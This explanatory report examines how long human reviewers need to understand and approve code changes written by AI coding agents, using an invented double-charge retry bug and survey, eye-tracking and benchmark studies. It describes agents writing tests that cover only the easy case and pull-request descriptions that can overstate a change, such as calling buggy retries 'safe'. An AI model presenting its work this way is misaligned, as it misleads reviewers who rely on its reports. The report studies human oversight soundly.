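# How long human reviewers need to understand and approve code changes written by AI

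## What happens when a person reviews a change written by an AI agent?

In code review, one software developer reads another's proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Teams review code to catch faults and so that more than one person knows how the program works. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these changes. Many now come from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase (the files that make up a program), edit those files, run tests and submit the result with little step-by-step direction. At the mid-sized software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), about nine in ten proposed changes carried the company's "created by AI" label by April 2026.

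Many teams still ask a person to approve changes written by an AI agent. How long that person needs depends on what counts as a review and which period is measured, but people often say "review time" without specifying either.

### From request to pull request

In an invented example, an online shop runs a payment service, a program that asks an outside payment company to charge customers' cards. Some charges fail because the network connection drops, and the shop loses those sales. Ruth, a developer at the shop, asks a coding agent to make the service retry failed charges. The agent works for twenty minutes and changes 66 lines in four files: 24 for a new retry routine, 9 in the existing code that sends charges, 3 of settings and 30 of tests. That size is typical of AI-written changes at the company He and colleagues studied, where the median after June 2025 was 66 changed lines, against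 41 for the company's other changes.

GitHub, a site where many teams keep their code, offers an agent called Copilot that follows much the same routine. According to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), Copilot works in its own cloud environment and checks its work with the project's tests and linter (a program that flags suspicious or untidy code) before uploading anything. It opens a pull request, adds its changes and then asks a person for a review, according to *Copilot coding agent* (2025).

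A pull request is a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before joining the shared codebase. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists its parts as a description with the discussion below it, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes in each file. The diff is compact because it leaves out nearly all of the codebase. Owen, the colleague the agent asks for a review, therefore has to look outside the diff to find out whether another part of the shop's software calls the payment service and has its own retry.

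Automated tests are small programs that run the code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Ruth's pull request passes all of them. On GitHub, a person may have to start these tests. By default, automated workflows do not run when Copilot uploads a change, because they can have access to secrets such as passwords. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to inspect the change before they click the button that runs the workflows. A person may therefore click that button on an agent's pull request before anyone has judged whether the code is correct.

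### How the customer pays twice

Brandur Leach's article for the payment company Stripe, *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, distinguishes three ways a request to charge a card can fail: the connection may never open, the call may break off midway, or the call may succeed but the connection may break before the reply gets back. In the last case, the customer has paid but the shop's software receives only an error, and if it sends the request again, the customer is charged twice.

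The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the shop's software attaches to a charge and sends again with every retry. The payment company recognises the key and returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. Ruth's agent included a key but put the line that creates it inside the retry loop, so every attempt carries a new key and the payment company treats the second attempt as a second purchase.

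The change would pass a review that checks only whether a key is present. The key's placement also has a plausible rationale. Under the rules in Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a repeated key returns the first result even if that result was a server error, so a programmer might well use a new key to keep the next attempt from returning the stored error.

The tests pass because the new ones, which the agent wrote along with the code, cover only an outright refusal. They replace the payment company with a stand-in that refuses the first attempt without charging anybody and accepts the second, then check that the customer paid once. No test makes the stand-in take the money and then lose the reply, so the passing result is sound evidence about an outright refusal but not about a lost reply. Reviewers sometimes miss this distinction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and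 Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on research into human oversight, reports that even experienced developers who supervise coding agents fall back on assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

### Ruth and Owen start from different places

If a team requires approvals on GitHub, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for a change does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this rule ensures an independent review before the change is merged.

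Ruth and Owen would not have the same chance of finding the fault in the same ten minutes, because they know different things. Ruth knows why the shop wants retries and what she asked for. If she thinks about it, she also knows that she wrote "failed charges" and never mentioned lost replies. But she did not write the 66 lines and may not have read them. Owen has the description, the diff and the test results, and he must work out the purpose of the change from a description that the agent may have written itself. But if he has looked after the billing code for years and remembers that a timeout often hides a successful payment, he may think of the lost reply sooner than Ruth would, since her wording has not steered him towards the simple case.

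If a person had written the change, they would have worked through the retry loop, and Owen could ask them why the key sits where it does. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that reviewers of human-written code also draw on what they know of the author's past contributions, familiarity with that part of the program and readiness to answer questions. When an agent writes the code, these signals are less direct, and responsibility can be split among whoever prompted the agent, submitted the change and maintains it later. The 239 practitioners surveyed said they looked instead at the expertise of the person who gave the prompt and whether the change was limited in size. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3% of them when the change was AI-written, compared with 14.6% when it was human-written. These answers record only what people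 believe they do, but the doubling fits Owen's situation, where Ruth may be no better able than he is to explain the code.

### What an approval records

When Owen finishes, he can comment, approve or request changes. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines "approve" narrowly, as a signal that the changes are ready to merge. Merging adds them to the shared codebase, which the shop will use to build the next version of its payment service. If the shop requires one approval and Owen gives it, the merge can go ahead.

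GitHub's record now shows that Owen approved the change and when, but not whether he opened all four files or could explain what happens after a lost reply. He could also have understood the change completely and withheld his approval because nobody had agreed who would handle refunds.

Researchers who have only the review records must look for indirect signs of attention. He et al. call a review substantive if it includes at least one comment written by a person, and silent if it is an approval without any comment. Silent approvals covered about half of all pull requests throughout their study. The distinction is a useful but rough sign of attention, because a careful reviewer with nothing to add will approve silently, and a hurried reviewer's objection to a variable name is enough to make a review count as substantive.

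An approval no longer has to come from a person. In September 2026 GitHub began letting administrators authorise Copilot to approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), these approvals count towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, so the shop could keep it away from anything that touches payments. Anyone who counts approvals to measure how much human review a team does will need to exclude Copilot's.

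### Three days in review, six minutes of attention

Suppose Owen's review runs as follows.

| When | What happens | Owen's minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The agent submits the pull request and asks Owen for a review | 0 |
| Monday, 15:00 | Owen opens the diff and asks in a comment for three attempts instead of five | 2 |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | At Ruth's request the agent changes the number, and the tests pass again | 0 |
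| Wednesday, 11:30 | Owen opens the pull request, then leaves for a meeting | 1 |
| Thursday, 14:57 | Owen skims the four files and approves; Ruth merges at 15:00 | 3 |

Pickup time is the wait between the submission of a change and the start of its first human review, which here is six hours. Elapsed review time is the calendar time from the first human review to merge or closure, including waiting, and here it is three days. Active review time is the time the reviewer spends reading, testing and thinking about the change. Owen spent six minutes, or 1/720 of the elapsed time. His review still counts as substantive by the usual definition because he left a comment. The comment was about the number of attempts, and the misplaced key passed review.

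Pickup and elapsed time are easy to study because software logs the events at either end. He and colleagues calculated both from timestamps. They counted a review as starting at the first comment or review from a person other than the author, because an automated reviewer that answers within seconds would otherwise reduce pickup time to almost zero. With author, month and size of change held constant, AI-written changes after June 2025 had an elapsed review time roughly 20% longer than other changes, and a pickup time roughly 15% longer. Longer reading would produce these increases, but so would longer queues or more days like Owen's Tuesday, so the figures can't show whether people read AI-written code more slowly.

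Active review time has to be measured differently. Meta (2022) described two measures that its engineers tracked together. "Time In Review" adds up the periods in which a change is waiting for a reviewer to act, so it would leave out the hours Owen spent waiting for Ruth and the agent. "Eyeball Time" is the total time that reviewers spend looking at the change. Meta wanted to reduce Time In Review, whose median was a few hours in early 2021, and monitored Eyeball Time as well, reasoning that a drop in it would reveal rubber-stamping. Eyeball Time only approximates active review time, because a diff can stay open on a screen over lunch, and a reviewer can try out the code in another window or think about it on the way home without looking at the diff.

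### What Owen knows at the end

The minutes Owen spends reviewing a change measure his effort, but whether he is fit to approve it depends on what he knows when he finishes. The established term for this among researchers who study pilots, drivers and other operators is situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will follow. Mica Endsley, who gave the definition its standard form in 1988, treats these as three levels, each building on the one before.

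The first level is perception, which Owen reaches when he notices that the service resends the charge after an error and that the line creating the key is inside the loop. The diff shows both facts but doesn't mark them as more important than the other 60 or so lines.

The second level is comprehension, where Owen has to combine what he sees with facts that are not in the diff. An error can occur after a payment has succeeded, and the payment company recognises a repeated charge only by its key. Given where that one line is, a customer can pay twice.

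At the third level, projection, Owen anticipates what the change will do once it is running. On an ordinary day, lost replies are rare and perhaps a handful of customers pay twice. On a day when the payment company responds slowly, many requests time out together and the service charges hundreds of people two or three times. Each charge looks valid, so no alarm goes off, and the shop first learns of the problem from customers. Owen needs this projection to judge how serious the fault is and whether the change can wait for a better test.

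In the same field, people are called "out of the loop" when they supervise automation without doing the work themselves and so lose track of it. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to developers who must review code after an agent has distanced them from it. Ruth has lost track of the retry loop in this way, and Owen was never involved in the work.

Takeover time is the time from an automated system's request for help to the person's first deliberate control action, such as braking after a self-driving car asks the driver to take the wheel. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues gathered average takeover times from 129 studies because the results varied so strongly.

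A time budget is the time a system or organisation allows a person before a decision or action is due. According to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a budget that is too short reduces drivers' safety and comfort, and one that is too long makes them less alert. If the shop required every review to finish within a day, Owen's time budget would be one day.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Owen would show it if, because the tests passed and the agent's description was tidy, he didn't trace what happens when a reply goes missing.

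## What must a reviewer know before approving?

To trace what happens after a lost reply, Owen must know that a reply can be lost after the customer has paid. That fact isn't in the 66 lines, but he might remember it from an old incident, find it in the payment company's documentation or hear it from Ruth. Researchers were studying which facts like this reviewers look for, and where they find them, well before agents wrote much code.

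### What reviewers ask about

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft. Developers ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about a defect, and most of those concerned simple logic errors. The researchers attributed the gap to reviewers' lack of understanding. Developers said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review, and much more than improving readability or style. Of the 873 developers who answered, 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review, and one explained that reviewing a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading far more than the change itself. Owen already knows the billing code, but a colleague from the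 shop's warehouse team would have to learn how the shop takes payments to make much sense of the 66 lines.

*Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) sorts reviewers' questions into seven kinds, based on 900 discussion threads that each began with a reviewer's question. The threads came from three large open-source projects (OpenStack, Android and Qt). Reviewers most often asked whether a different solution would work as well. Owen's one comment, about the number of attempts, is of this kind. The next most common questions checked whether the reviewer had understood the change correctly, followed by questions about why the project needs the change or why the author built it in a particular way. Less often, reviewers asked about the surrounding code (for example, when a condition would be false), whether part of the change was necessary, whether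 someone with more expertise could help, and whether the author could split the change into smaller ones.

The threads contain only what reviewers chose to ask in writing. They leave out what reviewers learned by reading the code, as well as the questions nobody thought to ask, which are the kind that matter for Ruth's change. Test adequacy and later maintenance aren't separate categories either, though a developer at a commercial firm told Pascarella and colleagues that he reads the tests to learn the context of a change. Rahman and colleagues, summarising earlier research, list dependencies, expected behaviour and tests among the things reviewers rely on.

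Reviewers got many of these facts by asking the author. In the open-source projects, the median wait for a first answer was under seven hours for nearly every kind of question. About 18% of the threads had no answer, although authors sometimes made the suggested change without replying. Asking can be quicker in an office. The developers at the commercial firm said they walk over to the colleague who wrote the code, and the reviewers Bacchelli and Bird studied talked to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time.

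### What practitioners say they need from an AI-written change

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions twice, once about changes written by people and once about changes written mainly by AI. Of these respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. Before inspecting the code closely, 64.9% trusted an AI-written change less than a human-written one, 24.3% trusted the two equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-written one more. When asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change.

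| What respondents said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| My initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| I approve once I can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If I can't verify one part in time, I block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If I can't verify one part in time, I approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
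| I check difficult logic by asking for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| I check difficult logic by running or inspecting tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| I check difficult logic by rewriting some of it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

When approving a person's change, reviewers most often relied on tests that covered the risky behaviour, but for an AI-written change they most often relied on their own reasoning. That is a demanding standard, because Owen has to think of a refused card, a connection that never opens and a lost reply before he can reason through them.

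Respondents reported using about as many kinds of check on AI-written changes as on human-written ones, with averages of 2.9 and 3.0. For AI-written changes, they ranked running the code, checking tests and reading the surrounding code higher by effort, and ranked working out the purpose from the description and writing feedback lower. They did not report how many minutes each activity took, so their answers can't show whether the whole review takes longer.

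Of the 225 people who answered the survey's question about what makes AI-written changes harder to approve, 158 described them as harder. Their most common complaint, from 40.5% of the 158, was missing project context. These reviewers had to check for themselves whether the code followed business rules, earlier decisions and constraints that nobody had written down. Another 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong.

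These are still self-reports, not observations of reviewers at work. Respondents knew that the study compared human-written and AI-written code, and the questionnaire always put the human version of a question first, with the AI version on the same page. Both may have encouraged them to report a difference. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The survey and the experiment could both be right, because the experiment varied only the label, while at work an AI-written change also arrives without an author who knows it.

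### Nobody to say why the line is there

When a person wrote the change, 77.9% of respondents based their initial trust partly on that person's track record. A track record helps a reviewer decide how closely to read. If a colleague had written payment code for the shop for three years without charging anyone twice, Owen could reasonably review her change faster than a newcomer's. The agent has no comparable history with the shop, and only 32.3% of respondents gave weight to the AI tool's reputation.

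Ruth can't fully take the author's place. 72.5% of respondents counted an author's familiarity with that part of the program as a reason for trust, but only 44.1% counted the same familiarity in the person who prompted the AI. The researchers warn that the different wording of the two options may explain some of the gap. A gap still makes sense in this case, because Ruth may know the payment service very well without having applied any of that knowledge to the retry loop.

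Owen also has no human author who might notice the mistake while explaining why the key sits inside the loop. If he asks the agent, he will probably get a fluent answer, perhaps the one about stored server errors, but he would have to check it just as he had to check the code. Some of the survey's respondents do ask agents to explain suspicious logic. Another respondent wrote that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to", so the reviewer had to work out anything that looked wrong.

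The lack of an author also matters after the merge, when somebody has to repair the code. Rahman and colleagues asked which items, supplied with a change, would most help an efficient review. About one respondent in eight picked a named maintenance owner, whether a human or AI had written the code. The share who picked the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" was 16.3% for human-written changes and 33.9% for AI-written ones. The respondents seem to want someone who understands the code, which a name on the pull request doesn't guarantee. Ruth could honestly make the statement only after reading the 66 lines. The researchers call the risk of merging code that no person can explain "understanding and ownership debt", but their survey didn't follow changes after merging, so it can't show how often the risk causes trouble.

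### How far the agent's description helps

With no author to question, a reviewer may turn first to the pull request's description. Agents write these descriptions themselves, and the text generally fits the code. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, used language models trained on code to score how closely descriptions matched their diffs. By this test, agents describe their changes at least as well as people do. Their pull requests averaged 0.94 out of a possible 1 on one measure and 0.83 on another, compared with 0.93 and 0.78 for people's.

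A similarity score can show that a text and a diff deal with the same subject, but it is a poor test of whether each sentence is true. "Adds safe retries with an idempotency key" would closely match Ruth's change, and only the word "safe" is wrong. Researchers call a mismatch between a description and its code change message-code inconsistency. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) points out that agents generate descriptions without human oversight, so misleading ones could appear in large numbers. Even an accurate description might not have helped Owen. It would leave out lost replies, because neither Ruth's request nor the agent's code deals with them. Seeing Ruth's original prompt would at least show Owen how little she had specified.

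*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined how people responded to 33,596 pull requests from five agents. OpenAI's Codex used many headings and lists in its descriptions, GitHub Copilot wrote long ones with blocks of code, and Cursor wrote polite plain text. People merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests and 43.0% of Copilot's. The median time from opening to merge or closure was about a minute for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot.

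Watanabe and colleagues report that pull requests with better-structured descriptions tended to get faster responses and be completed sooner. The evidence that structure itself helps is thin, because Codex, the only one of the five agents to use headings and lists often, also made smaller changes. The researchers list the type of task, the complexity of the code and the habits of each project as other possible explanations. The time to the first comment hardly depended on the agent. When half of an agent's pull requests close within about a minute, few people can have studied the description in that time, though some may have read the code before the pull request existed. Only 7,408 of the 33,596 pull requests (22%) received a comment from a reviewer.

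### Why passing tests do not settle the matter

Owen could skip most of these questions if every change that passed its tests were fit to merge. In 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how often such changes are fit to merge. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an agent receives the code and a description and writes a fix, which an automated grader then tests.

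METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the projects in the set: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests on GitHub as if they were real submissions, and either accepted each one or requested changes. The grader had passed 265 of these and failed the other 31. METR included the failures to check whether the grader was rejecting good work, and found that it had done so on one of the 27 problems they covered.

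Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, so a refusal doesn't always mean that a change is bad. To measure this, METR mixed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged in with the AI-written ones, without telling the maintainers where any change came from. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

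After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, averaged over five models. According to METR, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Of that half, some changes failed to fix the problem, some fixed it but damaged other parts of the program, and others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. With the newer Anthropic models, more of the shortfall came from code quality alone. To judge any of these points, the maintainers needed knowledge of the project that a passing test result did not give them.

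Some of METR's conditions favoured the agents. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed a grader, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which a project might normally require. Other conditions worked against the agents. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas the human-written changes had already been through a real review. A maintainer might also have recognised some of the human-written ones. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot produce acceptable changes.

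The models are also old by now, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (August and September 2025). Acceptance rose from the earlier models to the later ones, so "roughly half" is a poor estimate for today's agents. The study better supports the more general point, illustrated by Ruth's change, that a test result covers only the behaviour somebody thought to test. Unlike Ruth's agent, the agents in the study at least played no part in writing the tests that graded them.

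Consistent with this, reviewers told Rahman and colleagues that they run or inspect tests more often when code is AI-written, but less often regard tests as enough for approval. Both are sensible, because Owen can learn from the agent's tests which failure they simulate and then ask what other failures there are.

### What Owen would need to find out

For Ruth's change, the questions fall under the three levels of situation awareness like this:

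| Level | Question | Where the answer lies | Does the diff alone contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What does the service do when a charge fails? | The retry routine and the code that calls it | Yes |
| Perception | Where does the code create the idempotency key? | The retry routine | Yes |
| Perception | Does other software at the shop already retry payments? | The rest of the codebase | No |
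| Comprehension | Which failures did Ruth want to handle? | Ruth, or her prompt | No |
| Comprehension | Can a payment succeed although the shop receives an error? | The payment company's documentation, past incidents or Owen's memory | No |
| Comprehension | What does the payment company do with a second request that has a new key? | Its documentation | No |
| Comprehension | Do the tests cover a lost reply? | The new test file | Yes, for a reader who knows to look for it |
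| Projection | How many customers could pay twice on a slow day? | Logs of past timeouts and the number of orders | No |
| Projection | How would the shop notice, and who would make the refunds? | The alarm settings and the support team | No |
| Projection | Who will repair the routine if it goes wrong? | Ruth, or a colleague who agrees to do it | No |

Owen needed only the first row to comment on the number of attempts. The decisive question is whether a payment can succeed even when the shop receives an error. It can, but the diff doesn't show this. If Owen doesn't already know it, more review time will help only if he spends some of it looking outside the diff.

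The reviewer needs less information to reject the change than to approve it. One bad answer about the key is enough for him to request changes, and the answers to the projection questions then only help him judge how serious the fault would have been. To approve the change, he needs an acceptable answer to every question that could affect a customer's money. Rewording a help page would raise far fewer questions, and a reviewer with twenty changes waiting may first have to decide which ones need this much attention.

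## How many minutes does a careful reading take?

Owen spent six minutes on the 66 lines, a pace of 660 lines an hour. Since the 1970s, software engineers have recommended limits on the inspection rate, the number of lines read per hour of active review time. Even a lenient limit, from a 2006 study at Cisco, is 500 lines an hour. These limits all concern code that people wrote, so they are only a historical baseline for AI-written changes.

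### Speed limits for human-written code

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal way to review programs. He gave every participant a defined role and had the team sort the errors it found into categories so it could learn from its own records. According to *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book from the software company SmartBear, Fagan tried many variations before arriving at a procedure for reviewing up to 250 lines of code.

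*An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) lists the rules that formal inspections typically follow. Four people each prepare alone, reading about 100 lines an hour and never more than 200. They then go through the code together at about 125 lines an hour and never more than 250, in a meeting of at most two hours. By these rules, Ruth's 66 lines would take each person about 40 minutes of preparation and 32 minutes in the meeting, or nearly five working hours across the four of them. In Fagan's version, people prepare in order to understand the program and start looking for defects only when they meet, so more than half of that time would go on understanding the code.

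In *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), IBM told each site to adapt its time estimates to local conditions. Researchers still disagreed about what makes an inspection effective when Paulk reviewed their work. Weller had found that familiarity with the software and the speed of preparation mattered most. Eick and colleagues had found that people could catch 90% of the defects while preparing, which suggests that the meeting may be unnecessary and that an inspection may be closer to what Owen does alone at his desk. Fagan objected that many of the studies critical of inspections had examined ones that broke the rules.

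SmartBear collected a much larger set of 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers on three continents used SmartBear's review tool to check every change to Cisco's conferencing software before it joined the codebase. The tool recorded the lines, hours and defects for each review. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the company's summary of the results on AgileConnection, advises developers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, to take on about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that anyone who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code at all. Owen read at 1,320 lines an hour in his last three minutes, when he skimmed all four files.

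SmartBear sold the tool, so it had an interest in showing that quick reviews on a screen work. Its main measure, defects found per thousand lines, also has a weakness. It fell as reading speed rose, but the number of lines is part of both figures. SmartBear also reports that developers found about 15 defects an hour. A reviewer who finds 15 an hour at any speed will find 75 per thousand lines when reading 200 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. That constant rate is enough to make defects per thousand lines fall as speed rises, without any point at which reading suddenly becomes too fast.

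Fast readers may have found fewer defects per line because they missed more, or because they were reading simple changes that had little wrong with them. A count of the defects found can't separate these two explanations. SmartBear based its limit on session length partly on arithmetic, dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour to get one hour. It also cited a general finding that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes. Cisco's developers did not keep to the size limit. Their reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each, although a few very large reviews could account for much of that total.

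A fairer test compares the defects a reviewer finds with all the defects present, including those found later. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) applied this test to records from the Personal Software Process, a course in which programmers typically write ten programs and log their time and defects. The two data sets covered 371 and 246 programs. Reading speed affected the share of defects found, even after the researchers allowed for each programmer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

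In Paulk's earlier dissertation, which used data from the same course, code reviews within the limit of 200 lines an hour removed 52% to 55% of the defects, depending on the data set, while faster reviews removed 42% to 44%. Paulk found no speed at which performance clearly dropped. Keeping to the limit accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation between reviews, so a team that enforced it would still see very uneven results.

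In Paulk's statistical models, each extra hour of review per thousand lines was associated with a rise of two to four percentage points in the share of defects removed. Slowing from 400 lines an hour to 200 adds two and a half hours per thousand lines, which would correspond to a gain of 5 to 10 points. For a change the size of Ruth's, it adds ten minutes. Paulk suggests setting the rate for each person or by weighing costs, including the cost of repairing a defect later. Ten extra minutes are easier to justify when they might prevent hundreds of double charges than when the change only rewords a help page.

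The programmers on the course were reviewing their own code, so they already knew what it was for. They also reviewed it before compiling it, so some of the defects were slips a compiler would have caught. Owen knows less about the 66 lines he is reviewing, and the faults that remain in them have already passed the tests, so 200 lines an hour may be too fast for him. However, he may notice misunderstandings that an author would miss in their own code.

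### From lines to minutes

With an inspection rate, the time needed to read a change is easy to calculate:

**reading time in minutes = 60 × lines changed ÷ lines read per hour**

| Lines changed | At 100 lines an hour | At 200 | At 400 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 40 min | 20 min | 10 min | 4 min |
| 200 | 2 h | 1 h | 30 min | 12 min |
| 400 | 4 h | 2 h | 1 h | 24 min |
| 1,000 | 10 h | 5 h | 2 h 30 min | 1 h |

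At 200 lines an hour, a careful reading of Ruth's change takes about 20 minutes, and at 400 about 10. A change of 400 lines, the most SmartBear recommends reviewing at once, takes two hours at the slower rate, which is too long for one sitting of 60 to 90 minutes. Reading 1,000 lines at that rate takes five hours.

The reading time also depends on which lines count. Thirty of Ruth's 66 lines are tests. Without them, the time at 200 lines an hour falls from 20 minutes to 11, but Owen would then skip the file where he could see that the stand-in never loses a reply.

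### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses only the length of the change and Owen's reading speed. If he spent twenty minutes reading the diff alone, he wouldn't learn about lost replies.

Before he reads any code, Owen has to work out what the change is for and recall how the payment service behaves. Formal inspections set aside time for this. He also has to search unchanged files for other programs that retry payments, and the formula includes no time for that. Then he may want to run the service, because one test in which the reply goes missing would teach him more than rereading the retry loop.

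Lines also differ in difficulty. Owen can check three lines of settings in seconds, but to check the line that creates the key, he has to imagine each way a charge can fail. In Paulk's data, the more time programmers had spent writing each line, the smaller the share of defects they removed when they reviewed the code, even at the same reading speed. Difficulty may explain this, but Paulk was unsure, because some of the programmers may have been designing the program while they wrote it.

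Suppose that Owen has never seen a lost reply and wants to be sure before he approves. His time might go like this:

| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read Ruth's request and the agent's description | 5 |
| Read the 66 changed lines at 200 lines an hour | 20 |
| Read 100 unchanged lines in the program that calls the payment service, at the same rate | 30 |
| Check the payment company's documentation on repeated requests | 5 |
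| Write and run a test in which the reply goes missing | 15 |
| **Total** | **75** |

Apart from the two reading times, these minutes are invented to illustrate how easily reading the diff can become the smaller part of a review. Owen could be faster if he searched the codebase for "retry" and ruled out most of those 100 lines in a minute. A colleague who remembers an earlier incident might look straight at the key and reject the change after five minutes, having read a fraction of it. Somebody new to the billing code might need the whole morning. All of them would be reviewing the same 66 lines, so the length of a change is a poor guide to how long a particular person needs, though it's useful for spotting reviews that were too short to include a careful reading.

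### Timing reviewers at work

Review software can record attention more directly than the inspection studies did. Meta measures both time in review and time spent on the page that shows the change. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) used both measures to test new ways of suggesting reviewers.

In one of their experiments, which covered 12,500 authors, some changes had been sent to a whole team with no one person responsible. When the software assigned one of its top three suggested reviewers to these changes, time in review fell by 11.6%. The researchers found no sign that reviewers were rushing, so reviews can finish sooner without people reading less.

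Rigby and colleagues judged this by comparing how long reviewers spent on the page, which works even if the recorded times are slightly too long for everyone. To determine how many minutes a change requires, they would also have needed to find out what reviewers understood when they left the page.

### An experiment with eye trackers

An eye tracker records where on the screen someone is looking, so unlike a page timer, it can measure the time spent on each function. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used one in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* to find out whether people read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it.

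The 32 participants worked in 20 software organisations and averaged seven years of industry experience. Each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. They wrote comments and then chose to approve, comment or request changes, as on GitHub. A participant who spent all ten minutes on an average-length file read at about 460 lines an hour, which is within the range SmartBear gave as its recommended maximum.

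The researchers took human-written code from two open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021, when ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were not yet available. They cut each file down until it could stand alone and planted faults in it, such as a wrong variable or a call to the wrong function. They supplied no tests because they wanted to study how people understand code by reading it.

In two of the four files that each participant saw, a label marked one or two passages as AI-generated. The label gave a date, the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the name of the tool, CodeForgeAI, which the researchers had made up so that nobody would have an opinion of it. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one. Any consistent difference in how the two groups read the passage therefore came from the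 label.

The researchers used eye movements to measure how long people attended to a passage and how thoroughly they read it. To get the time, they added up the length of every fixation, a moment when the eye stays on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, long enough to take something in. They judged thoroughness by the length of the saccades, the quick jumps between fixations, because people make short jumps when they read closely, almost word by word, and long ones when they skim or skip.

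Participants looked at labelled code for longer. On six lines with nested conditions, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15, or a third. On a 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%, which implies roughly 25 seconds without the label. It made no meaningful difference on very short and simple code. Difficulty seems to have mattered more than length, because the label had much less effect on a five-line function that followed the same pattern as its neighbours than on the six lines with nested conditions.

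The label's estimated effect on the length of the jumps was close to zero. For most passages, the average jump was roughly 85 to 110 pixels, and the averages with and without the label differed by 2 or 3 pixels. For the two shortest passages, the averages differed by 20 to 25 pixels, about the width of a word, but in opposite directions. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent longer on code they thought was AI-generated without reviewing it more thoroughly, even though many said in interviews that they had been more careful.

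That conclusion depends on how well the length of a jump measures thoroughness. If Owen stopped at the line that creates the key and thought through three kinds of failure, his fixations would last longer while his jumps stayed the same length, and he might understand a good deal more. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Chandrika, Amudha and Sudarsan in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more of the faults. In their own experiment, they told participants beforehand that nobody would assess their performance, and they did not score whether participants found the planted faults, so it is unclear whether the extra seconds helped.

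The label's effect on a longer review is also hard to estimate. At the rates found for the two passages, the label would add 40 to 55 seconds to a reading of 66 lines. But if the percentages carried over to a 20-minute reading, it would add 7 to 12 minutes. The experiment doesn't show which estimate is closer, because the percentages cover only the time people's eyes rested on a short passage, not the time they spent writing comments or looking at other parts of the file. Khojah and colleagues expect the extra time to grow with complexity, which concerns them because agents can now change many parts of a program at once. Their passages were too short to test how far that growth continues.

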